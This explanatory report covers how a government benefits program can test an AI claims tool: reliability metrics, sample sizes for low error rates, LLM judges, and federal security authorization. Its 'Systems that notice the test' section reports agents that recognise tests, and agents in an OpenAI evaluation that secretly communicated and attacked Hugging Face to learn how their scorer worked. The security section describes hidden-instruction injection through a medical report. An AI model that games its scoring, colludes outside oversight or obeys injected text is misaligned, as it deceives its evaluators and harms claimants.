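| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
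| | Harm severity | How harmful its violations are |

To calculate outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and find p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if the runs split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The steady tool scores 1. Five runs slightly overstate the erratic tool's consistency. It would average about 0.71, compared with 0.64 over a very large number of runs, because all five runs sometimes agree by chance.

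The first version of the study made agents look less consistent than they were, because a mistake in its formula gave every task without a unanimous result a score of zero. Several readers spotted the mistake and the final version corrects it, but the researchers had already sent their comment to NIST.

Robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If an agent gets 90% of tasks right normally and 81% when testers rephrase the instructions, its robustness to wording is 81/90, or 0.9.

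To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is after each task. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. For the Brier score, the researchers average the squared differences between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), then subtract that average from 1 so that higher is better.

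A tool can have excellent calibration but useless discrimination. Suppose the erratic tool reports 90% confidence on every claim. It is perfectly calibrated because it is right 90% of the time, but a caseworker can't use its confidence figure to decide which claims to check. Its Brier score would still be 0.91, better than the 0.84 of the best agent on the Princeton dashboard. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score alone to represent predictability in their overall results. They describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but this one isn't entirely so, because a tool that is usually right can score well with an uninformative confidence figure.

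For safety, another language model reads the record of each task, looks for broken rules and rates the harm of each violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. The researchers keep this score out of the overall reliability figure, which averages the other three dimensions, so that good results elsewhere don't hide a rare disaster. But the safety score also relies on an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks and an agent that commits a very serious one in 1% both get 0.99. An agency should look at the violation rate and the severity separately, and preferably read the serious cases.

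### Reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy

The version of the study that informed the comment to NIST covered 14 models from 2024 and 2025, with over 500 benchmark runs. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on GAIA's 165 tasks and on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks. They ran each task five times, tried five rephrasings of its instructions, made software tools fail at random a fifth of the time, and changed the format of the data.

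Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of new models, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench, where the tasks are fairly structured, and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newer models in the final version, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

On the Princeton University dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. More accurate agents are usually more reliable, but there are exceptions. One agent with 27.6% accuracy has a reliability of 0.76, while another with 52.8% accuracy has a reliability of 0.73. The higher reliability doesn't make the less accurate agent useful for deciding claims, because a tool that fails nearly every task is also very consistent.

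Some dimensions of reliability have improved more than others. Calibration has improved noticeably, and recent models break fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation. Most agents cope well when a software tool fails or a data format changes, but many cope less well when instructions are rephrased. The dashboard's top agent for reliability scores 0.84 on wording, which means that it lost about a sixth of its successes when the phrasing changed. Outcome consistency is modest even for the best agents. The same agent scores 0.83, which could mean that its runs split four to one on about a quarter of the tasks.

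Discrimination, or how well a tool's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, is probably the most worrying result for a benefits program. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, with 80.0% accuracy, scores only 0.54 on discrimination, when guessing would give 0.5. With confidence figures like these, caseworkers who saved time by checking only the recommendations a tool was unsure about would miss nearly as many errors as if they had picked the claims at random.

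Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models may vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways. Developers may also have worked on calibration and safety during training and paid less attention to consistency, but the researchers couldn't check this because the companies keep their methods private.

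A reasonable objection is that reliability will improve on its own as models do, because a tool that is always right is also always consistent. The researchers accept this for perfect accuracy, but reply that models are nowhere near it on realistic tasks. This seems right for now. Inconsistency becomes less of a concern as a tool approaches perfection on a particular job, because fewer errors leave less room for it.

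The comparison between accuracy and reliability also depends on how the researchers built their scale. A rise of ten percentage points in accuracy is not really comparable to a rise of 0.1 in an average of several metrics. Part of the consistency score measures whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order, which matters for an audit but may not matter to a claimant who gets the right decision either way. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each. Its individual metrics are therefore better evidence than its overall trend, and neither can replace a test on real claims.

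### Easy questions, sixteen times over

More recent models look better, at least on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from the same three companies on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those in each group differ only in details such as names, order or layout. To limit contamination, the researchers published 112 questions and kept the rest private.

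Each model answered every question six times. The ordinary score is the share of answers that are right. The stricter score uses pass^4, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, its ordinary score for that question is 83%, but its pass^4 is 33% because only five of the 15 possible sets of four answers avoid the mistake. A group's score is the product of the pass^4 figures for its four questions, which is the chance that all sixteen drawn answers are right.

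The five best models got 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the stricter score, which required consistency. Small differences between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter score.

Some of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all sixteen tries right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because they kept missing the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, got 97.8% of single tries right and answered 97.5% of questions correctly on all four tries. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, fell from 68.7% to 52.6% on the same measures. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter score came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions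 that it sometimes got right.

A steady failure is easy to work around only if someone can recognize the cases in advance, and Kelly and colleagues found that this can be difficult. When a model failed one question in a group, it was only slightly more likely to fail the others. For the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had only one question that the model got wrong, and it answered the other three correctly every time. The claims program might therefore find that its tool always misreads one particular claim, send all similar claims to its staff, and discover that the tool would have read nearly all of them correctly.

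Image tasks are a more obvious place to restrict a tool's use. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging positions, caused 73% of the wrong answers. On the stricter measure, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text questions but 64% to 89% on questions with pictures. Reading text in images was one of the hardest categories for the models, although it was one of the easiest for people. A government program that receives scanned forms and handwritten letters should test a tool on those separately.

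An agency should also test the tool at the settings it will pay for. Models can be set to reason more or less before they answer, and more reasoning costs more. At its lowest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on single tries fell only from 97.8% to 94.9%, but its stricter score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. A vendor could test the tool at the highest setting, sell it at the lowest, and report only the drop of about three percentage points in the single-try score.

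The researchers chose questions that at least one model had failed, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary work. People working without calculators or other aids got 90.8% of the original questions right, and the researchers didn't ask them to answer all four versions repeatedly. The exam has no long tasks or software tools, so it can't show whether the newest agents have overcome the problems that Rabanser and colleagues found.

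### Systems that notice the test

All of these tests depend on a system behaving the same way during the test as it would at work. Advanced models can sometimes recognize a test, or try to find out how it is scored, and then behave differently. In the GAIA tests, for instance, the file locations given to the agents included the benchmark's name.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organization METR sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked.

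Those agents were taking a hacking test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. A claims tool that only outputs approve or deny has far less opportunity to do anything similar. But agencies are starting to use agents too. A good score is weaker evidence if the system may have been working toward the score instead of the task. As a precaution, the claims program could mix its test claims with live ones in the same format, so that nothing identifies them as a test.

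### NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks

The main federal guidance on benchmark testing is a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), which NIST released on January 30, 2026. It is meant for technical staff who test AI systems, including staff at organizations that only use them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes these practices as preliminary and voluntary, and says automated benchmarks can't meet every objective.

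The draft divides evaluation into three stages. Evaluators first decide what to measure and choose a benchmark that measures it. They then design and run the test, recording the settings and looking for bugs. Finally, they analyze the results, share the details and qualify their claims. NIST suggests reporting results for individual items as well as averages, and releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did. It also warns that a prompt's format can affect the results. If vendors followed this advice, an agency could at least find out what a 90% score referred to.

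NIST closed the comment period on March 31 and does not appear to have published a final version. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes that evaluate AI, still referred people who test agents to AI 800-2, along with the Princeton study.

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the Princeton researchers support the draft's structure but think it concentrates too much on capability. The draft mainly explains how to measure what a model can do, even though NIST's own risk management framework treats being "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI. The draft treats the number of runs per item as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement because a single run can't show whether a failure is consistent or random. They also want evaluators to rephrase instructions, simulate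 faults, and compare a system's stated confidence with its results, which the draft doesn't mention.

They similarly advise evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average, and not to present a single run as proof of reliable performance. They also consider transcripts essential for judging safety, while NIST presents releasing them as an emerging practice. On τ-bench, they learned from transcripts that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

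NIST could fairly answer that a guide to benchmarks doesn't have to cover every property of a system, and that more runs cost more money. But the extra cost is probably small for an agency. The main expense in testing the claims tool is paying experienced staff to establish the right answers, which they only have to do once per claim. If they do it for 200 claims, running each claim five times, and then five more times with different wording, takes 2,000 readings, or about half a day of normal work for the tool. The program would learn a lot about how steady the tool is on those 200 claims, but it would not have tested the rest of the million.

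## How much testing does it take to show a low failure rate?

The benefits program can show that its tool is wrong on less than 1% of a million claims by checking a random sample of about 300 and finding no errors. To show that the tool is wrong less than once in a million claims, the program would need to check about three million with no errors, which would take three years to arrive.

### Three hundred claims without a mistake

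Suppose the tool is wrong on a fraction p of all claims. If the tests are independent, so that an error on one claim doesn't make an error on another more likely, the tool's chance of getting n randomly chosen claims right in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tool that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting 100 claims right in a row, so a perfect score on 100 claims is weak evidence that a tool's error rate is below 1%. For 299 claims, the chance drops just below 5%, so 299 claims without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

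For other sample sizes, the upper limit on the error rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, this is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. A perfect score on only 20 claims, which M-25-21 would allow the program to report, gives an upper limit of about 14%.

| Error rate to rule out | Errors a year at that rate | Tests needed with no errors | Tests needed with one error | One reviewer's time for the error-free test |
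|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 473 | 19 working days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 9 months |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | 7.5 years |
| One in a million | 1 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 750 years |

The last column is based on an experienced caseworker taking half an hour to work out the right answer for each claim. The tool could read the claims much faster.

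If the program wants to allow one error, it has to add the chance of exactly one error to the chance of none, and solve (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05 for n. For an error rate of 1%, this gives 473 claims. The program has to decide in advance whether to allow the error. If it tests 299 claims, finds one error and then adds another 174 claims to try to pass the one-error test, it will clear a tool with a 1% error rate about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The chance of wrongly clearing a tool also rises if the vendor keeps submitting new versions. Out of ten versions that are each wrong 1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a perfect score on 299 fresh claims.

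Requiring a perfect score also rejects many good tools. A tool that is wrong 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, would pass the 299-claim test only 22% of the time. The program could instead test 2,000 claims and allow up to 12 errors. Passing would give the same 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, but the tool with a 0.5% error rate would pass about 79% of the time. The larger test would take one reviewer about six months, which seems reasonable for a tool that will affect a million people a year.

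### Tests that resemble each other

The 299 claims count as 299 tests only if they are independent. Claims from the same clinic may use the same form and odd abbreviations, so a tool that misreads one will probably misread others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by the design effect, which gives the effective sample size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. It equals 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tests in each cluster (here, the claims from one clinic) and r is the correlation between results in the same cluster.

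If the program takes ten claims from each of 30 clinics and r is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 300 claims then provide as much information as about 158 independent ones, and a perfect score rules out error rates above 1.9% instead of 1%. With 25 claims from each clinic, the design effect would be 3.4. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses these same values to show that even modest clustering matters in AI testing, where testers often generate many prompts from a few templates.

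Some real evaluations have had much worse clustering. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each of its underlying rules, and models tend to get nearly all the questions about a rule right or nearly all wrong. The correlation is about 0.9, so the whole benchmark gives as much information as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this clustering raises the margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

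Running the same claims repeatedly also creates clusters. If the program runs 200 claims ten times each to check the tool's consistency, it gets 2,000 results. But if the tool gives the same result every time it runs a given claim, r = 1 and the effective sample size is still 200.

The program can't estimate r from a test with no errors, because it has none to compare. The usual formula for a margin of error also fails, because it gives a margin of zero when every answer is right. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating margins for small, clustered evaluations and found that only a Bayesian method that modeled the clusters was accurate at all sample sizes. An easier way to avoid the problem is to draw claims at random from the whole country, with no more than one from any clinic.

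### Which claims the result covers

In February 2026, NIST published AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The guide distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

Suppose a benefits program has 500 test claims. If the tool gives the same answers every time, a single run measures its benchmark accuracy exactly. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain because another 500 claims might have been harder, and rerunning the tool on the first 500 won't remove that uncertainty. The program needs to know the generalized accuracy, since it has already decided the test claims. The rule of three also applies to generalized accuracy, if the program drew its test claims at random.

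Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three common benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on new questions of the same kind. A vendor could thus truthfully say that its model beat a rival on a benchmark without good evidence that it would do better on new questions.

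The guide recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but not in AI evaluation. In the simplest version, the evaluator estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty, and uses both to calculate the chance of a right answer. The evaluator treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. On the NIST data, this method gave about the same accuracy figures as simple averages but with narrower margins of error. It requires more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check.

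Mixed statistical models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The AI models tested averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, their results were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. If the claims tool behaved as the models did on the tables, the program would do better to look for the types of claim it gets wrong than to run every claim several times.

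NIST also found that question writers' difficulty labels on a science benchmark were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. A program that filled its test with the claims its staff find hard could easily miss the ones that are hard for the tool. Mixed models add little when a tool has made no errors, because the results then provide almost no basis for estimating its ability.

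A change in the mix of claims can raise a tool's error rate above its limit even if the tool stays the same. Suppose the tool is wrong on 0.5% of ordinary claims and 10% of claims that involve a new illness. While the new illness accounts for 2% of claims, the overall error rate is 0.69%. If its share rises to 10%, the error rate becomes 1.45%, or 14,500 errors a year. An attack is an extreme case of a changed mix because the attacker chooses what to submit.

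Rare groups are hard to test even when the mix is stable. In the earlier example, 20,000 of the million claims came from people with an uncommon illness, and the tool was wrong on 25% of them. A random sample of 299 claims would include about six from this group. The tool has an 18% chance of getting all six right, and six correct answers only rule out error rates above 39%. To show that the group's error rate is below 1%, the program needs 299 claims from that group. A random sample would have to include about 15,000 claims to contain that many, so the program should use stratified sampling, which means sampling each group separately and then weighting its results by its share of all claims when calculating the overall rate.

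### When the grader is wrong

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they miss one in five, perhaps because the tool's explanation sounds convincing, a tool that is wrong on 1% of claims will appear to be wrong on only 0.8%. The program then needs 373 claims with no error found by reviewers, instead of 299.

Because human reviewers are expensive, many evaluators use a second language model as a judge. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to test whether a tool's failure rate is below a set maximum when the judge makes mistakes. If the tool gets a share p of its answers wrong, and the judge flags a share t of wrong answers and a share f of right ones, the judge will flag f + (t − f)p of all answers. People have to check a smaller set of answers to estimate t and f, and the tool needs a better result to pass because those estimates are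 uncertain.

This works badly for the claims tool. Suppose the judge flags 90% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. It would flag 2% of a perfect tool's answers and 2.88% of the answers from a tool with a 1% error rate, so the program has to detect a difference of less than one percentage point. If staff estimated t and f from 1,000 right answers and ten wrong ones, the program could accept the tool under the formula only if the judge flagged less than about 2.1% of its answers, even if the judge read 100,000 of them, so a perfect tool would barely pass. In the same time, staff could have checked about 1,000 of the tool's answers themselves and, if they found no errors, ruled out an error rate above 0.3%.

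A judge is more useful when the limit is less strict. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with a permitted failure rate of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 labels from a judge. In that setting, the test is better at recognizing good models with a sufficiently accurate judge than with human labels alone.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) examined how often using a language model as a judge would save human work. They had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, making 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Using the judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed for only six pairs on a text benchmark and for none on a benchmark with pictures. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgments of GPT-5.5, but an evaluator using it would have needed four times as many human labels as one who checked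 the answers directly. The judges usually recognized right answers, but several also accepted many wrong ones.

### Errors in a long job

The 20-step job in the earlier example succeeded about 82% of the time. Suppose the claims tool became an agent that took 50 steps per claim, and each step still had an independent 99% chance of being right. It would complete only about 61% of claims without an error (0.99^50). To complete 99% of claims without an error, it would have to get each step right 99.98% of the time.

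Steps in real jobs may not be independent. Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent's chance of failing might be about the same for every minute the task would take a person. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks, and would reach 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds. He presented this as a tentative baseline, and in 2026 he concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that data on many different tasks can't establish this. If agents fail quickly at tasks that are too hard for them, the tasks still running later will be easier, and the risk will appear to decline even if it is constant within each task.

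Other studies have found that agents can do better or worse on long tasks than they would if each step succeeded or failed independently. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of short segments on their own, which would predict a 35% success rate for chains of 20 if the segments were independent. It completed 72.7% of the chains, partly because the benchmark did not grade every intermediate step. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the independent calculation as only a baseline, because an agent may correct its own errors or build on them.

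The program can avoid this dispute by testing claims from start to finish and counting any wrong final result or harmful action as a failure. To rule out a 1% failure rate, it needs to test 299 claims without a failure, which involves 14,950 steps. Testing steps individually wouldn't save work, because it would take about as many to show the required 99.98% success rate per step.

### Why testing runs out

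Some software needs a much lower failure rate than a benefits program does. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about ten billion hours, or over a million years, on average before failing. If engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

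Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even one failure per billion hours means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so the requirement isn't absurd. But they reached the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli about testing. They calculated that if a program has run for some period without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only a 50% chance of running for the same period again without failing. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). If the same formula is applied to claims instead of hours, a tool that has just got 299 claims right has about a 7% chance of getting through the next working day's 4,000 claims without an error.

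Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures by a factor of less than four. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need fresh evidence afterwards. The same is probably true when a vendor retrains a language model to correct an error, since retraining can change its answers to claims it used to get right.

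Butler and Finelli allow one theoretical exception, a slow system that engineers can test quickly. The claims tool is a bit like this, because the vendor could run many copies at once and process three million old claims in a short time. However, testers must also check whether each answer is right, which would take one reviewer 750 years of work. A later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), acknowledges that faster computers have made very extensive testing feasible, but says that engineers then have more reason to doubt the test software and the means of recognizing a wrong answer.

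Littlewood and Strigini also reject a common reading of their original article, that nobody can ever show a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 or 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. Some engineers have gone further and argued that probabilities for software faults waste resources and encourage self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it, and that the calculation has the benefit of showing how little confidence the evidence supports. Their reply seems right, especially for an agency that would otherwise have only a vendor's assurance.

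Testing can readily show an error rate as low as 1% or even 0.1% on ordinary claims. Some failures would be much worse than a wrong recommendation. If the tool became an agent, it might delete payment records or send thousands of medical files to the wrong address, and the program would want the chance of such a failure to be far below one in a million. The program can't show this by running test claims alone.

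### Starting from what the agency already knows

Testers usually know something about a tool before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them state what they already believe about its error rate, called the prior, and update that belief with the test results. If the program starts by treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, it needs 298 claims without an error to become 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, which is almost the same number as without a prior. But if a nearly identical tool has done well in a similar program, and the agency decides that this is worth 200 error-free tests, the program needs only 98 more.

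The agency now has to justify the 200. Littlewood and Strigini show that a good record may provide little support. If a developer's last n products all met their requirements and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will do so is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five successes. They also calculate that an engineer who tests a program for 1,000 hours can conclude that it will probably run for a million hours without failing only if they essentially believed this before testing.

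One response is to use a range of priors and report the least favorable result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates this worst case for a program's chance of running without future failures. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to language models. It weights each type of task by how often users request it, uses results on one type to refine estimates for similar ones, and reports a range for the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. It assumes that every task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. This suits a tool that reads one claim at a time, but the paper excludes agents whose later steps depend on earlier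 ones.

### Looking where the errors are

Testers can also save work through importance sampling, which means testing more of the cases that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the imbalance afterwards. If claims with foreign pensions make up 1% of real claims but 50% of the test, each error on one of them counts as only a fiftieth of an error in the overall rate.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used it on three small language models that rarely fail at simple arithmetic problems. They generated the problems from templates, varying the names and numbers. Errors were concentrated in certain values. For one template, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers first sampled at random, then shifted the sampling toward values that had caused failures over several rounds. In the best case, ordinary random sampling would have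 needed 156 times as many runs to get an equally precise estimate. Most of the savings were much smaller, often between twofold and tenfold, and in a few cases there were none.

A computer can calculate the right answers to Kim and colleagues' arithmetic templates, but not to most benefit claims. The program could still test parts of the job with clear rules this way, for example by generating thousands of claims with different dates and incomes to see whether the tool applies a cutoff correctly. It couldn't use this method to test whether the tool correctly judges if someone's back pain prevents them from working. Even for arithmetic, when some combinations of model and template had no failures in a million runs, Kim and colleagues could conclude only that the failure rate was below about five in a million, with 99% confidence.

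A tool's stated confidence can also guide sampling, even if it is poorly calibrated. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by stated confidence and checked a random sample from each group. With 200 human labels divided in proportion to group size, their estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 2.46 percentage points, slightly less than the error of about 2.8 points expected from ordinary random sampling. When they instead checked the same number of answers from each group, the error rose to 4.56 points because they used too many labels on small groups.

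*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the chance of extremely rare failures. The method interrupts a model while it is writing, copies the partial answers that seem to be heading toward the failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the final estimate is still correct on average. To choose which answers to copy, it uses the model's internal activity, which an agency usually can't see when it rents a model online, so a vendor is in a better position to use the method. It also estimates the chance of failure for only one fixed prompt at a time, so the program would still have to choose which claims to study.

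### Two tools, or a tool with less power

Combining two tools may be an easy way to get a very low error rate. If each is wrong on 1% of claims and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one claim in 10,000, or 100 a year. Staff could review the claims on which the tools disagree.

Experiments with ordinary software give reason to doubt this. In one, described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose each claims tool is wrong on 0.1% of easy claims and 9.1% of hard ones, and a tenth of claims are hard. Each tool's overall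 error rate is still 1%, but both are wrong on about 830 claims a year instead of the 100 expected if their errors were independent. Language models trained on much of the same text may well have trouble with the same claims. To show that two tools fail together on less than one claim in 10,000, the program would have to test the pair on about 30,000 claims, just as it would to show that failure rate for a single tool.

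Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, engineers could not assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed more safety than that had to have separate protection. The benefits program could likewise make a wrong recommendation less harmful by preventing the tool from stopping any existing payment and setting a fixed limit on what it can approve.

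A separate check on the tool's output can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the program wants fewer than ten very large wrongful payments in a million claims. Showing that the tool alone achieves this would take about 300,000 claims. If a separate check stops at least 99% of these errors, the tool only has to make them on fewer than one claim in 1,000, and showing that takes 2,995 claims. The program also has to test the check, and it would be enough for the check to stop all of 299 large errors made by the tool. The program would have slightly less confidence in the combined result, since either test could have passed by luck. The errors used to test the check must also resemble those the tool will make in real use. A payment limit is easier to verify than a second AI tool because it takes only a few lines of ordinary code to compare an amount with a maximum. A payment limit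 doesn't help people whom the tool wrongly recommends denying, so the program still has to measure that error rate directly.

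## What does a federal security authorization show about an AI tool?

A payment limit protects the claims program only if nobody can switch it off, and a leaked medical file harms a claimant even if the tool's recommendation is accurate. Before an agency runs a system like the claims tool, a senior official must therefore sign an authorization to operate (ATO), accepting the security and privacy risk of running it. The signature is evidence that someone has examined how the agency and the vendor protect the system, but it is very weak evidence that the tool recommends the right decisions.

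### From impact level to signature

The program first rates the harm a security failure could do, under a NIST standard called FIPS 199. It considers confidentiality (keeping data from people who shouldn't see it), integrity (preventing improper changes to data) and availability (keeping the system running). Each is rated low, moderate or high, which roughly means limited, serious, or severe to catastrophic harm. The highest rating sets the level for the whole system. Caseworkers could manage without the claims tool for a day or two, so its availability might rate low. But leaked medical files would seriously harm claimants, so the system is at least moderate.

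Staff then select the system's required safeguards, called controls, from SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls. NIST provides a baseline set for each impact level, and staff adjust it to fit their system. Typical controls limit what each account can do, record events in a log and scan for known flaws. Engineers put the controls in place, and the team documents how each one works.

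Assessors check the controls by reading those documents, interviewing staff and running tests. Suppose they find that 40 former caseworkers still have working accounts. If the team can't fix this at once, it records the weakness and a deadline in a "plan of action and milestones". The authorizing official reads the assessment and the plan, and decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. She can refuse, attach conditions, or authorize the system while some weaknesses are still unfixed. Once the system is authorized, staff monitor it for as long as it runs and may have to repeat some of the earlier work after a major change.

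### A secure tool can still be wrong

For the claims tool, an assessor would check which caseworkers can open which files, whether the system encrypts them, how quickly the vendor installs security patches, what the logs record, and who can access the servers that host the tool. Some of this also helps with reliability. For example, if the program discovers in June that the tool has been misreading a form since March, it can use good logs to find the affected claims.

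Integrity, in the FIPS 199 sense, is about improper changes to information. An intruder changing an approval to a denial is an integrity failure, but the tool can recommend a wrong denial while every security control works as intended. Its 10,000 wrong recommendations a year could all be sent encrypted, from fully patched servers, to caseworkers with the proper access.

Hidden instructions are also hard to catch with ordinary security checks. The medical report with white text in its margin arrives through the normal upload page, from someone entitled to file claims. A virus scanner finds nothing because the attack is an English sentence. SP 800-53 includes a control for checking input, and a careful assessor could use it to ask about hidden instructions. But input checks usually look for problems such as the wrong file type or an impossible date.

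If the tool becomes an agent, the assessor would also look at its permissions. Suppose its account can read records and suspend payments. The assessor can object to permissions the agent doesn't need for its job, such as deleting records. But if the program has decided that suspending payments is part of the job, that permission is legitimate. An attacker who takes control of the agent through a hidden instruction can then suspend payments too, and the log will show an approved account taking a permitted action.

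The benefits manager's acceptance of AI risk under M-25-21 does not replace system authorization, as Vought wrote in a footnote. The manager and the security staff could easily both fail to address hidden instructions, because the manager may consider them a security problem while the security staff may consider them a fault in the model. Vought told agencies to update their system authorization policies for AI where necessary by late December 2025, but left the details to them.

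### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST is trying to fill this gap with control overlays. An overlay adapts SP 800-53 to a particular kind of system by selecting controls and explaining how to apply them. NIST plans overlays for assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. In January 2026, it released an outline of the predictive AI overlay with example controls (NIST, 2026). The outline is written for organizations that already have the moderate baseline in place.

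One example is least privilege (AC-06), which means giving each user only the access they need. This control is already in the moderate baseline, but NIST explains that it also applies to machines and AI agents. An organization should consider giving each automated service its own identity and limiting it to specific data. The claims tool could then open only the file for the claim it is reading, not the other 999,999 files.

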